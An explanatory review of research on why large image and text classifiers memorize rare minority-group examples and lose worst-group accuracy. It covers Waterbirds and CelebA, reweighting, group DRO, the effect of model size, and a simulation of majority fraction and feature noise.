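# Memorization of minority-group examples as a cause of poor worst-group accuracy in large models

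## What are minority groups, and what does it mean to memorize them?

Neural networks that classify images can reach high accuracy on average and still fail on kinds of images that were rare in training. One explanation is that a network with enough capacity can use a feature that works for most of its training images and memorize the rest, but this memorization does not help it classify new images. Researchers have studied this explanation since about 2019, mostly with the image datasets Waterbirds and CelebA.

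Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, trained a model to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear against water and 95% of the landbirds against land. Only 56 of the 4,795 pictures show a waterbird on land, such as a gull in front of a bamboo forest. The model was a ResNet-50, a standard image network, and started from pretrained weights. By the end of training, its accuracy was 100.0% both on those 56 pictures and on the rest. On new pictures its average accuracy was 97.3%, but it scored only 60.0% on the combination of bird and background it handled worst, where random guessing would give 50%. In a follow-up, *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found that their large models did worst on waterbirds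 on land.

### Groups and training objectives

The classifier should predict the label $y$, which is either waterbird or landbird. The bird itself is the core feature, the part of the input that is relevant to the label in every picture. The background is a spurious attribute $a$, which matches the label in most training examples but does not determine it. The pixels that show the background are the spurious feature.

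A group is the set of all examples that share one combination of label and spurious attribute, $g = (y, a)$. Two labels and two backgrounds make four groups. In the majority groups the attribute agrees with the label (waterbirds on water, landbirds on land), and in the minority groups it does not. Worst-group accuracy is test accuracy on the group where it is lowest. Some papers report worst-group error instead, which is 100% minus that figure:

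$$\text{Err}_{\text{wg}}(w) = \max_{g}\ \Pr\,[\,\text{model } w \text{ predicts the wrong label} \mid \text{group } g\,]$$

The usual way to train a classifier is empirical risk minimization (ERM), which means choosing the weights $w$ that make the plain average of the loss $\ell$ over all $n$ training examples as small as possible:

$$\hat{R}_{\text{ERM}}(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(w; x_i, y_i)$$

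Under this objective a group with 1% of the examples contributes about 1% of the terms. Reweighting corrects for that by multiplying each example's loss by the inverse of $\hat{p}_g$, its group's share of the training set, so that all groups count equally:

$$\hat{R}_{\text{rw}}(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{\hat{p}_{g_i}}\, \ell(w; x_i, y_i)$$

On Waterbirds this gives each waterbird on land about 62 times the weight of a landbird on land.

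A model is overparameterized if it has more capacity than it needs to fit every training example, and it is interpolating if it has reached zero training error. An overparameterized model may not be interpolating if its training stopped early. A near-perfect fit limits what reweighting can do, because if the loss on every example is close to zero, so is any weighted average of those losses. The reweighted objective then can't distinguish a network that has learned to recognize birds from one that has memorized the minority-group pictures.

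### What is in the two datasets

Waterbirds is a dataset of composite images. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues cut birds out of photographs from the Caltech-UCSD Birds collection, using the pixel-level outlines that come with it, and pasted them onto scene photographs from the Places collection. Seabirds such as gulls and puffins, and waterfowl such as mallards and grebes, count as waterbirds; all other species count as landbirds. Water backgrounds are oceans or natural lakes, and land backgrounds are bamboo or broadleaf forests. Because the researchers made the images themselves, they could balance the validation and test sets so that each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water.

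CelebA is a dataset of celebrity face photographs labelled with many attributes. Here the label is hair colour, blond or not, and the spurious attribute is gender. The images are real photographs rather than composites, so the imbalance was already in the collection, and the test set is as skewed as the training set.

*Mind the GAP* (2024) lists the size of every group, and its training counts add up to the totals that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues reported. Work from 2026, such as *SAGE*, still uses the same division.

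| Dataset | Group | Training images | Share of training set | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds | Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 642 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 642 |
| CelebA | Non-blond woman | 71,629 | 44.0% | 9,767 |
| CelebA | Non-blond man | 66,874 | 41.1% | 7,535 |
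| CelebA | Blond woman | 22,880 | 14.1% | 2,480 |
| CelebA | Blond man | 1,387 | 0.9% | 180 |

The table shows how the same network can have 97.3% average accuracy and 60.0% worst-group accuracy. For Waterbirds, the average test accuracy weights each group by its share of the training set. If a group has 1.2% of the weight, misclassifying 40% of its examples lowers the average by less than half a percentage point.

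The terms "majority" and "minority" fit CelebA less well. If the pattern is that women are blond and men are not, the groups that break it are blond men and non-blond women, but non-blond women are the largest group. In practice, "the minority" on CelebA means blond men, as in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026). The shortcut is also weaker. A classifier that used only the background would get 95% of the Waterbirds training set right. A classifier that labeled every woman blond and every man non-blond would get 55% of the CelebA training set right, while one that labeled everyone non-blond would get 85%. Gender is still informative, since 24% of the women in the training set are blond and only 2% of the men are, but it can help only a network that also looks at hair.

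The ERM network of Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues nevertheless showed an even wider gap on CelebA than on Waterbirds. Its worst-group accuracy was 99.9% in training and 41.1% in testing, while its average test accuracy was 94.8%. The test set has only 180 blond men, so classifying one more of them correctly raises that group's accuracy by over half a point. Differences of a few points between methods on this dataset therefore deserve some caution.

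### Three meanings of "memorize"

In its loosest sense, memorization describes how a model treats a whole group. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues use the term informally when a model fits the minority points in training but seems to do so through patterns that do not generalize. A network that misclassifies waterbirds on land even in training has not memorized them, because it has not fitted them. This kind of memorization is easy to check by comparing the group's training and test accuracy, but the comparison does not show which particular images were memorized.

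A stricter meaning concerns one example at a time. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gave what he believed to be the first formal definition. For a training algorithm $A$, a training set $S$ and its $i$-th example, the amount of memorization is

$$\text{mem}(A,S,i) = \Pr_{h \sim A(S)}[h(x_i)=y_i] \;-\; \Pr_{h \sim A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x_i)=y_i]$$

where $S^{\setminus i}$ is the training set without that example and the probability covers the randomness of training, such as the initial weights. Suppose that networks trained with the gull picture always get it right, and that of the networks trained without it 30% do. The gull then scores 0.7. Feldman treats a label as memorized when the score exceeds some fixed value, for instance 0.5. The same quantity goes by the name of self-influence, and *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorization in machine learning, adopts it as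 the formal definition.

Computing the memorization score directly would mean retraining many times for every example, or millions of training runs for a set of 50,000. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, instead estimated it by training a few thousand networks, each on a random 70% of the data. For each image, they compared the networks that had trained on it with those that had not. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, about 32% of the training images scored 0.3 or more.

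The leave-one-out score and the group-level meaning are linked on average. Feldman points out that the expected score over a training set equals the expected gap between training and test accuracy. The same reasoning applies to a single group, because a waterbird on land that the network has not trained on is like a new one from the test set. So if a network has 100% training accuracy and 60% test accuracy on a group, the scores in that group should average about 0.4. High self-influence in the minority therefore partly restates its poor test accuracy, but the individual scores also show which examples have high self-influence.

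Fitting a training example with a high memorization score can still help a model predict other examples. Feldman argued that memorizing can be necessary for good accuracy. When data contain many rare subtypes, the model may have only one training example of a subtype to learn from, and fitting it improves predictions on others of that subtype. Feldman and Zhang found evidence for this in 1,641 pairs of ImageNet pictures, in which one memorized training image noticeably raised accuracy on one particular test image. For memorization to explain poor accuracy on minority groups, the fit must rest on details peculiar to the example and not carry over to new members of its group.

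The third meaning is defined directly in terms of those details, and it exists only in simplified models. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues analysed a linear classifier whose input contains a core feature, a spurious feature and many coordinates of pure noise. With enough noise coordinates, the noise in one example hardly overlaps with the noise in any other. A model can then correct its prediction on one example by putting a large weight on that example's noise, while barely changing its other predictions. In a photograph, the counterpart might be the exact arrangement of bamboo stalks behind one gull. No one can cleanly separate such details from the rest of a real picture, so results about noise weights apply to real networks only by analogy.

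Research on language models also uses "memorization" to mean reproducing training text verbatim, which *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) lists as exact memorization. The argument about minority groups does not involve this sense of the word.

### Why a network can memorize at all

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained standard networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, after replacing its labels with random ones. Although the labels had no relation to the images, an Inception network with about 1.6 million parameters reached 100% training accuracy. Its test accuracy was 9.8%, about what guessing gives. The same architecture reached 85.8% test accuracy when trained on the true labels with no additional regularization. Networks also fitted images made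 of random pixels. On ImageNet, which has over a million images in 1,000 classes, training accuracy with random labels reached 95.2%.

They also proved that a two-layer network with $2n + d$ parameters can express any labelling of $n$ examples with $d$ input values each. For the 4,795 Waterbirds training images, in colour at 224 by 224 pixels, that is about 160,000 parameters, compared with around 25 million in a ResNet-50. The proof concerns a much simpler architecture than ResNet-50, but it gives a rough idea of how little capacity is needed to memorize the training labels.

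The closest parallel to minority groups is an experiment in which Zhang and colleagues corrupted only some of the labels. Training error went to zero at every level of corruption, while test error rose steadily as more labels were corrupted. The networks had learned the regularity that remained and memorized the corrupted labels. To a classifier that relies on the background, the 240 minority pictures in Waterbirds, 5% of the training set, look mislabeled. Unlike random labels, however, their labels can be predicted from the pictures, because the bird is visible. A network has enough capacity to memorize those 240 pictures, but that doesn't explain why training would lead it to do so when it could learn a rule based on the bird.

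### The causal claim

The claim is that when a spurious feature predicts the label for most training examples, a network with enough capacity relies on that feature and memorizes the exceptions. Since this can bring training error to zero, the argument goes, training does not push the network towards the core feature, and it misclassifies new examples from the minority groups. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues explain this as a preference for the solutions that memorize the fewest examples among all those that fit the training set perfectly. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2025) describes how, over the course of training, memorization removes the loss that would otherwise have forced the network to learn the core feature.

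Three separate statements are packed into this, and each could be false while the others hold.

One possible explanation for poor worst-group accuracy is that the network memorizes the minority examples. If so, removing a picture from the training set should reduce the network's accuracy on that picture far more for minority pictures than for majority ones.

Another explanation is that the network neglects the core feature, meaning that the feature has too little effect on the prediction. It must have some effect, because a classifier that used only the background would score close to zero on waterbirds on land, not 60%, and no classifier could reach 94.8% on CelebA from gender alone. Neglect has two possible causes, which call for different remedies. The network may never have represented the feature well, or it may have represented it well but given it too little weight in the last layer.

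The last claim, that memorization causes the neglect, is the hardest to establish. The causation might run the other way, with a network first relying on the background for some other reason and then memorizing the examples this leaves unexplained. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues acknowledge that training may disfavour a core feature because the rule based on it is more complex. When Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues stopped ERM training on Waterbirds after one pass through the data, worst-group accuracy was 7.1% in training and 6.7% in testing. The network failed on its worst group despite having memorized almost none of it, so memorization is not needed for a network to start relying on the background. The claim can only be that memorization lets the network keep relying on it once training, especially with reweighting, penalizes errors on the minority heavily. Testing that requires an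 intervention, such as making memorization harder and checking whether worst-group accuracy rises.

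## What happens to minority groups when networks are made larger?

Research on model size and minority groups began with a training method that stopped helping once networks could fit everything. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues wanted a classifier that did well on every group, so they trained it on whichever group had the highest loss instead of on the average over all examples. This method, group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), minimizes

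$$\hat{R}_{\text{DRO}}(w) = \max_{g}\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i:\,g_i = g} \ell(w; x_i, y_i)$$

where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in group $g$. Their algorithm keeps a weight for each group. At every step it raises the weight of a group in proportion to how badly the network is doing on it, rescales the weights so that they sum to one, and updates the network using the weighted loss.

"Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts" compared group DRO with ERM on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI. In MultiNLI, a model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The spurious attribute is the presence of negation words such as "never", which appear most often in contradictions. With standard settings and long training, a ResNet-50 on the images and the language model BERT on the sentences classified at least 99% of every group's training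 examples correctly. Group DRO then had little or no advantage in worst-group test accuracy on two of the three datasets. Both methods scored 41.1% on CelebA, and on MultiNLI group DRO scored 66.4% against 65.7% for ERM. Like reweighting, group DRO has nothing left to correct once the loss on every example is close to zero.

Waterbirds fits this explanation less well. Group DRO reached 76.9% worst-group test accuracy there and ERM reached 60.0%, although both networks classified every training picture correctly. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues nevertheless describe group DRO as no better than ERM in this setting. Every group has at least 642 test pictures, so the 17-point gap is too wide to come from the choice of test pictures, though some of it could be luck in training. Two networks can evidently fit the training set equally well and still differ a lot on new minority examples.

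They reported results for reweighting only after tuning the regularization and the stopping time. With this tuning, reweighting reached 88.0% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, compared with 63.7% and 47.8% for ERM. They cited earlier work on its failure in networks with zero training error, including a 2019 study in which Byrd and Lipton found that weighting examples had little effect on neural networks without regularization. Weak regularization makes it easier for a network to fit every training example. Adding parameters should do the same, and the follow-up study tested whether it also harms minority groups.

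### Larger models trained with reweighting

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues trained all the models in their main experiments with the reweighted loss. For CelebA, they used a ResNet-10, a shallow relative of ResNet-50, and varied its width, which sets the number of channels in each layer, from 1 to 96. They mention no pretraining for these networks. They trained each one for 50 passes through the data with weak default regularization. Because the worst-group error fluctuated between passes, they averaged it over the last ten.

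The narrowest network misclassified 12.4% of its worst group in training and 25.6% in testing. As the networks grew wider, their training error fell to zero and their worst-group test error rose above 60%.

The Waterbirds experiment varied size in a different way. The researchers ran every picture through a ResNet-18 that had already learned from ImageNet, and kept the list of numbers $x$ that its last layer produced. They did not train this network any further. They then multiplied $x$ by a random matrix $W$ with $m$ rows and set all negative results to zero:

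$$\phi(x) = \text{ReLU}(Wx), \qquad W \in \mathbb{R}^{m \times d}$$

They trained a logistic regression, a linear classifier, on these $m$ random features with practically no regularization. They trained only this classifier on Waterbirds, so $m$ controlled its capacity. They varied $m$ from 1 to 10,000.

The best model had 90 random features, with a worst-group error of 17.7% in training and 26.6% in testing. Every model with zero training error had a worst-group test error of at least 42.4%. On both datasets, average test error fell as model size increased, so selecting a model by average error alone would have led to a large one.

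As on Waterbirds, the large CelebA models did worst on the smallest group, blond men, although they had fitted all of its training examples. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues point out that the large models could have learned the same general rule as the small model and memorized only the examples that this rule gets wrong. That would also have brought training error to zero, while keeping the rule that worked for the minority. Training produced a different solution, so the explanation has to include which of the models that fit the data training tends to produce.

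The random-features experiment isolates the effect of capacity better than the ResNet-10 experiment does. All of its classifiers start from the same fixed description of each picture, so one with 10,000 random features has no more information about the bird than a small one. The larger classifier's failure on the minority therefore can't come from poorer image features. Widening a ResNet-10 changes which features the network learns as well as how much it can memorize.

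The small CelebA network was also a weak classifier overall. Its average test error was 11.3%, compared with 13.3% for labelling every face non-blond. Shrinking the network therefore helped blond men but greatly reduced average accuracy, so it is more useful for diagnosing the problem than for fixing it.

### The same models without reweighting

When Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues repeated both experiments with ERM, worst-group error was high at every size, above 50% on CelebA and about 44% on Waterbirds. But average error kept falling, to 4.6% on CelebA at width 96 and 4.2% on Waterbirds at 6,000 random features.

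Under ERM, then, the failure already exists in small models. A small model cannot fit all the training data, and it presumably lowers the average loss most by fitting the majority at the expense of the minority. A large model fits the minority training examples too, but in a way that does not generalize to new ones. Both have similar worst-group test error, so that error alone is not enough to tell whether a model has memorized anything.

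*An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* provides evidence that large models lose the benefit that reweighting gives small ones. On Waterbirds, reweighting reduced worst-group error from about 44% to 26.6% in a small model, but only to 42.4% at best in models with zero training error. This finding is narrower than the claim about large models in general that the paper's title could suggest.

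This is also what we would expect if the memorization account is right. Reweighting makes errors on minority examples count more in the training loss. A small model can avoid these errors only by learning a rule that works for the minority group, but a large model can memorize the examples instead.

### Larger models under ordinary training

Reweighting by group requires a group label for every training example, and in practice these labels are often missing. Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) therefore studied model size under ERM alone in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*. They trained ResNets with 18 to 152 layers, several depths of VGG (an older image architecture), narrowed versions of ResNet-18 and MobileNet (a network designed for phones), and BERT models of different depths and widths. The ResNets and BERT models started from either pretrained or random weights.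 The researchers kept the training settings fixed within each series and trained until average training accuracy was at or near 100%. They also reshuffled the data into new training and test sets with the same group proportions to check that the trends held.

The experiments used Waterbirds, MultiNLI, the usual CelebA task, and a second CelebA task in which the label is lipstick and the spurious attribute is earrings.

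Larger models did not do worse on the worst group in any of these series. Size made almost no difference for networks trained from scratch. For pretrained networks, worst-group error fell steadily with size on Waterbirds and MultiNLI and stayed flat on both CelebA tasks. Pretrained networks also did better than those trained from scratch. Pham and colleagues therefore advised practitioners to use larger pretrained models when they lack group labels, and group DRO when they have them.

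In the paper's most quoted comparison, going from a pretrained ResNet-18 to a pretrained ResNet-152 reduced worst-group error on Waterbirds "by approximately 18.39%". Pham and colleagues do not say whether this is a relative reduction or a difference in percentage points. If the smaller network had an error of 60%, a relative reduction would leave about 49%, and a difference in points would leave about 42%.

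### Why the two studies reach different conclusions

The two studies differ mainly because of the training objective. Pham and colleagues reran the 2020 experiments with ERM and got roughly the same results as Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues had with ERM. On Waterbirds, worst-group error fell as they added random features, then stayed around 50% beyond about 1,000 features. On the hair-colour task, it fell close to 50% at large widths. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues saw error rise with size only under reweighting, which Pham and colleagues did not test.

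The range of model sizes also matters. The 2020 experiments range from models too small to fit their training data to models that fit all of it, and much of the reported contrast is between models that can fit all the data and models that can't. The standard ResNets in the later study have between about 11 million and 58 million parameters. Even the smallest can memorize all of Waterbirds, so comparing them reveals little about what happens when a model first becomes large enough to memorize its training data.

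A ResNet-152 pretrained on ImageNet can memorize more than a pretrained ResNet-18, but it also starts with better image features. If those features make birds easier to recognize, then a rule based on the bird leaves fewer training examples to memorize, and relying on the background helps less. In the experiment with random features, only the capacity grew. The flat results for networks trained from scratch are consistent with this explanation, since the larger networks didn't start with better features.

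The flat results for pretrained networks on CelebA show that better features are not always enough. One possible reason is that ImageNet has dozens of bird classes and none for hair colour, so pretraining on it may help more with birds than with hair. Pham and colleagues leave the effect of pretraining to later work.

These results rule out the crude version of the memorization account, in which every increase in capacity lowers accuracy on minority groups. They do not rule out the 2020 version, because it concerns what happens when a model becomes able to memorize examples that the training objective would otherwise force it to learn from. They also show that fitting the minority examples does not determine how well a network classifies new ones, since networks that all fit nearly every training example can still have quite different worst-group accuracy, depending on how they were initialized.

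### Class balance and pretrained networks

In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) studied class balancing, a training choice that Pham and colleagues had left out. Class balancing gives every label, such as blond or non-blond, equal influence without using group labels. Methods include discarding examples of the larger class until both are the same size, drawing the smaller class more often during training, and giving the smaller class's examples more weight in the loss.

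They fine-tuned pretrained networks without stopping early. They used six sizes of ConvNeXt-V2, a newer image architecture, and five sizes of BERT for text, ranging overall from roughly 3 million to 100 million parameters. Besides the datasets above, they used CivilComments, where a model judges whether an online comment is toxic and the spurious attribute is whether the comment mentions an identity such as a religion or gender.

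LaBonte and colleagues report that larger models generally had better worst-group accuracy when trained with a suitable form of class balancing. The gains were up to 12% among models that fitted every training example and up to 40% among models that did not. Without balancing, or with an unsuitable form, increasing model size either made no difference or reduced worst-group accuracy, most severely on CivilComments.

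The suitable form of class balancing depends on which class the small groups belong to. In Waterbirds, one small group, landbirds on water, belongs to the larger class. Discarding landbirds until the classes are equal in size cuts this group from 184 pictures to about 56, and worst-group accuracy falls. In CelebA, the only small group is blond men, who belong to the smaller class. Discarding non-blond faces keeps all 1,387 pictures of blond men and raises their share of the training set from 0.9% to 2.9%. This method worked best on CelebA.

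Drawing the smaller class more often, or weighting it more heavily, failed in a way that resembles the 2020 experiments. On CelebA and CivilComments, networks of fixed size lost worst-group accuracy as training continued with these methods, until they did no better than they would have without balancing. LaBonte and colleagues believe that the networks overfit the minority group within the smaller class, because each of its few examples comes up so often. In both this work and the 2020 experiments, extra weight on rare examples did not prevent poor accuracy on new examples from the same group once the network had closely fitted the training examples. The researchers inferred overfitting from the accuracy curves, though, and did not measure how much individual examples influenced the network's predictions for those same examples.

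They also retrained the ResNets from Pham and colleagues with their own settings. On Waterbirds, class balancing made the effect of size much more favourable, whether they trained the whole network or only its last layer. On CelebA, it raised worst-group accuracy at every size but didn't change the trend with size. They conclude that the earlier results may understate how well large models perform.

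They misdescribe the 2020 work in a way that makes the literature look more contradictory than it is. They attribute the fall in worst-group accuracy as networks got wider to ERM on unbalanced classes, but it occurred in models trained with group reweighting. Under ERM, worst-group accuracy was poor at every width.

Across these studies, the effect of size follows the objective and the starting weights:

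| Study | Objective | Image or text features at the start | Worst-group accuracy as models grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, CelebA | Group reweighting | No pretraining mentioned | Falls |
| Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, Waterbirds | Group reweighting | Pretrained and frozen | Rises up to 90 random features, lower once training error is zero |
| Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, both datasets | ERM | As above | Poor at every size |
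| Pham and colleagues | ERM | Random | Roughly flat |
| Pham and colleagues | ERM | Pretrained | Rises on Waterbirds and MultiNLI, flat on CelebA |
| LaBonte and colleagues | Suitable class balancing | Pretrained | Generally rises |
| LaBonte and colleagues | No balancing, or an unsuitable form | Pretrained | Flat or falls |

Group reweighting and class balancing are different methods, so the last two rows are only partly comparable with the first two. Balancing the classes in CelebA gives blond and non-blond faces equal influence, but women still outnumber men by more than 16 to 1 among the blond faces. Errors on blond men therefore count for less in training than they do under group reweighting.

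### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

The broadest recent study of model size, *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026), tested 194 public vision-language models with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters. None had been fine-tuned on the biased data. Such models learn from pairs of images and captions, and can then classify a picture "zero-shot", without further training, by checking which of several descriptions, such as "a photo of a person with blonde hair", matches it best.

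Across all the models, size had a rank correlation of 0.48 with worst-group accuracy on CelebA. On UrbanCars the correlation was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. UrbanCars is a set of composite pictures in which both the background and a second object are correlated with the type of car, so there are two shortcuts a model could learn. The amount of pretraining data was a more consistent predictor, with correlations of 0.57 on CelebA and 0.41 on UrbanCars.

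The correlation on CelebA probably overstates the effect of size, because larger models often differ from smaller ones in other ways too. Sarridis and colleagues therefore compared models of different sizes with the same family, training data, image resolution and patch size. Across 26 comparisons, the larger model gained an average of 2.63 points in ordinary ImageNet accuracy, but lost an average of 0.56 points in worst-group accuracy on CelebA and 4.22 points on UrbanCars. The changes on UrbanCars were large in both directions, with the larger model doing better in 12 comparisons and worse in 13, so the average there is weak evidence that size does harm and better evidence that it does not reliably help.

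These results don't test memorization of minority examples, because the models never trained on the CelebA or UrbanCars labels. In the matched comparisons on CelebA, their worst-group accuracy was between 78.9% and 87.6%, about twice the 41.1% of the ResNet-50 that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues fine-tuned on CelebA with ERM. Part of that gap must come from much larger pretraining sets. But the zero-shot models also could not learn from CelebA that blond hair is rare, particularly among men. Their results suggest that recognizing blond hair on men is not especially hard, and that fine-tuning on the skewed training set contributed to the ResNet-50's failure.

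The recent evidence is thinner for language models. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) fine-tuned models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters to answer questions about people they had learned about and to reply "I don't know" to questions about anyone else. Stronger spurious correlations in the data made the models recall fewer facts and refuse fewer of the unanswerable questions, and the effect was about as large in the larger models as in the smaller ones. The study measures recall and refusal rather than accuracy by group, so it is only indirect evidence about minority groups. It suggests that, within this range, size alone does not make a fine-tuned language model robust to spurious correlations.

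Neither of these newer studies settles how size affects a pretrained network fine-tuned with group reweighting until it fits every example, the case that would most directly extend the 2020 experiments. The class-balanced networks of LaBonte and colleagues come closest. On Waterbirds and CelebA, worst-group accuracy kept rising as these networks grew well beyond the size at which they reached zero training error, but on CivilComments it fell slightly beyond that size. LaBonte and colleagues could not explain the difference, but they suggest that it may depend on how clean the spurious feature is compared with the core feature, which Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues had varied in simulations.

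## Which properties of the data make a large model memorize the minority?

The effects of these properties are hard to test on photographs, because making a background clearer or a bird fainter changes much else in the image. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues therefore made an artificial dataset. In it, they could directly set the majority fraction (the share of training examples that belong to majority groups) and the spurious-core information ratio (which compares the noise in the spurious and core features).

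### The simulation

The training set has 3,000 examples. Each has a label $y$ and a spurious attribute $a$, both of which are either 1 or −1, and its input is a list of 200 numbers. The first 100 numbers depend on the label and the other 100 on the attribute:

$$x_{\text{core}} \mid y \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mathbf{1},\ \sigma^2_{\text{core}} I_{100}), \qquad x_{\text{spu}} \mid a \sim \mathcal{N}(a\mathbf{1},\ \sigma^2_{\text{spu}} I_{100})$$

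Every core number is the label plus random noise, and every spurious number is the attribute plus random noise. In the default setting, the noise variance is 100 for the core numbers and 1 for the spurious numbers, so the information ratio $r = \sigma^2_{\text{core}} / \sigma^2_{\text{spu}}$ is 100. The majority fraction is 0.9, so the attribute agrees with the label in 2,700 examples and disagrees in 300. In Waterbirds, the majority fraction corresponds to how often the background suits the bird, and the information ratio corresponds to how clearly a picture shows land or water compared with the kind of bird.

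The classifier was the same reweighted logistic regression on random features as in the Waterbirds experiment.

The results resembled those on photographs. The lowest worst-group test error, 28.5%, came from a model too small to fit all the training examples. Worst-group error levelled off at around 55% in very large models, although they had lower average error than the small models. The large models classified new majority examples very well but did poorly on new minority examples, even though they had fitted every minority example in training. With ERM instead of reweighting, worst-group error was above 48% at every model size.

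To check that the spurious feature was responsible, the researchers replaced it with zero-mean noise that did not depend on the attribute. An overparameterized model then had the lowest worst-group error. The large models could still memorize just as much, so the capacity to memorize does not harm the minority by itself.

They then varied the two quantities one at a time. When the groups were balanced, large models had a lower worst-group error than any small model. Raising the majority fraction increased worst-group error at every model size and worsened large models' performance relative to small ones.

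The simulation varied the information ratio by changing only the noise in the spurious feature, so the core feature stayed equally useful. Worst-group error hardly changed for small models but rose for large models as the spurious feature became less noisy. Small models did better than large ones only at ratios of about 1 or more. In this simulation, larger models did worse on the minority only when the minority was small enough and the spurious feature was clean enough. Average error fell with model size in every setting.

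### Counting the exceptions

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues explain these results by how many examples a model would have to memorize depending on which feature it uses. In their conference slides, a model that uses the spurious feature has to memorize the minority, while one that uses the core feature has to memorize outliers in all four groups. The default setting allows a rough estimate of both numbers.

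Averaging an example's 100 core numbers cancels most of the noise. The average is centred on the label and has a variance of 100/100 = 1, so its standard deviation is also 1. A rule that predicts the sign of this average fails when the noise pushes it more than one standard deviation in the wrong direction. With $\Phi$ as the cumulative normal distribution, the expected number of exceptions is

$$3{,}000 \times \Phi(-1) \approx 3{,}000 \times 0.159 \approx 476$$

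The average of the 100 spurious numbers has a standard deviation of only 0.1, so its sign nearly always matches the attribute. A rule that uses this average misclassifies the 300 minority examples and almost no others. It misclassifies fewer training examples than the core rule as long as the minority makes up less than about 16% of the training set.

The same estimate shows why the information ratio matters. At a ratio of 1, the spurious average is as noisy as the core average, and the spurious rule leaves about 680 exceptions, well above 476. With a 10% minority, the two rules leave equally many exceptions at a ratio of about 2. This is the same order of magnitude as the ratio at which large models started to do worse than small ones, which was about 1.

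Neither rule describes what the large models did, however. The spurious rule would misclassify nearly all new minority examples and the core rule about 16% of them, while the large models misclassified around 55%. They must have used both features. A simple way to combine the features is to add $w$ times the spurious average to the core average and predict the sign of the sum. If $p$ is the majority fraction, and the small amount of noise in the spurious average is ignored, this leaves the fewest exceptions when

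$$w = \tfrac{1}{2} \ln \frac{p}{1-p}$$

The table gives the resulting estimates for 3,000 examples. They are calculations from the default noise levels, not results of the simulation.

| Majority fraction | Exceptions, spurious feature only | Exceptions, core feature only | Exceptions, best combination | Error of best combination on new minority examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1,500 | 476 | 476 | 16% |
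| 0.80 | 600 | 476 | 336 | 38% |
| 0.90 | 300 | 476 | 210 | 54% |
| 0.95 | 150 | 476 | 121 | 68% |

For a majority fraction of 0.9, the estimated minority error of 54% is close to the simulated 55%. In the combined rule, the best weight on the spurious feature increases gradually as the minority shrinks, with no sudden switch at a minority share of 16%.

This combination also has the lowest average error on new data with the same majority fraction, which helps explain why ERM gave poor worst-group error at every model size. Reweighting moves a small model away from this combination, but it doesn't change how many examples a large model has to memorize.

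The count is rough because it considers only whether each prediction has the right sign. With enough random features and no regularization, logistic regression approaches a max-margin classifier, which also requires every training example to be far enough from the boundary. The model therefore still has to do some memorizing for an example that is on the correct side but too close, and it has to do more for an example far on the wrong side than for one just across the boundary. Many of the examples that the core rule classifies correctly are too close, while nearly every exception to the spurious rule is far on the wrong side.

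A better approximation penalizes each example by the square of its shortfall from the required margin. The spurious rule then has a lower total penalty than the core rule only while the minority is below about 13%, rather than 16%. The combination of the rules with the lowest total penalty misclassifies about 58% of new minority examples, so the agreement with the simulation does not depend on counting only signs.

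Both estimates also assume that the model averages the coordinates perfectly, but it has to learn this averaging from noisy examples. The best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, while the ideal core rule would have 16%.

The two quantities also interact when no memorization is possible. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, analysed a linear network trained on large and small clusters of examples. They assumed unlimited data, so memorizing single examples would gain nothing. Larger clusters had more influence on the final classifier, but only if the examples within each cluster varied enough. In a small nonlinear network trained on four clusters, changing the cluster sizes likewise moved the boundary only when the clusters were wide. So finding that a model's errors depend on the majority fraction and on noise is not enough to show that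 it has memorized anything. The simulation's stronger evidence for memorization is that large models failed under reweighting while small ones did not.

### The majority fraction in Waterbirds and CelebA

Waterbirds fits the simulation fairly well. Its majority fraction is 0.95, so a rule that uses only the background misclassifies 5% of the examples. A rule that uses only the bird would leave fewer exceptions only if it misclassified fewer than 5%.

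The two minority groups in the simulation are equally large and would behave alike, but those in Waterbirds have different error rates. For an ERM network, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues report errors of 40% on waterbirds on land and 21% on landbirds on water. Waterbirds on land are the smaller group. Waterbirds are also the rarer class, so when a picture is hard to classify, predicting "landbird" is right more often on average.

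Only about 55% of CelebA's training images fit the pattern that women are blond and men are not. The simulation suggests that large models should help the worst group at that majority fraction, but they harmed it in the reweighted CelebA experiment.

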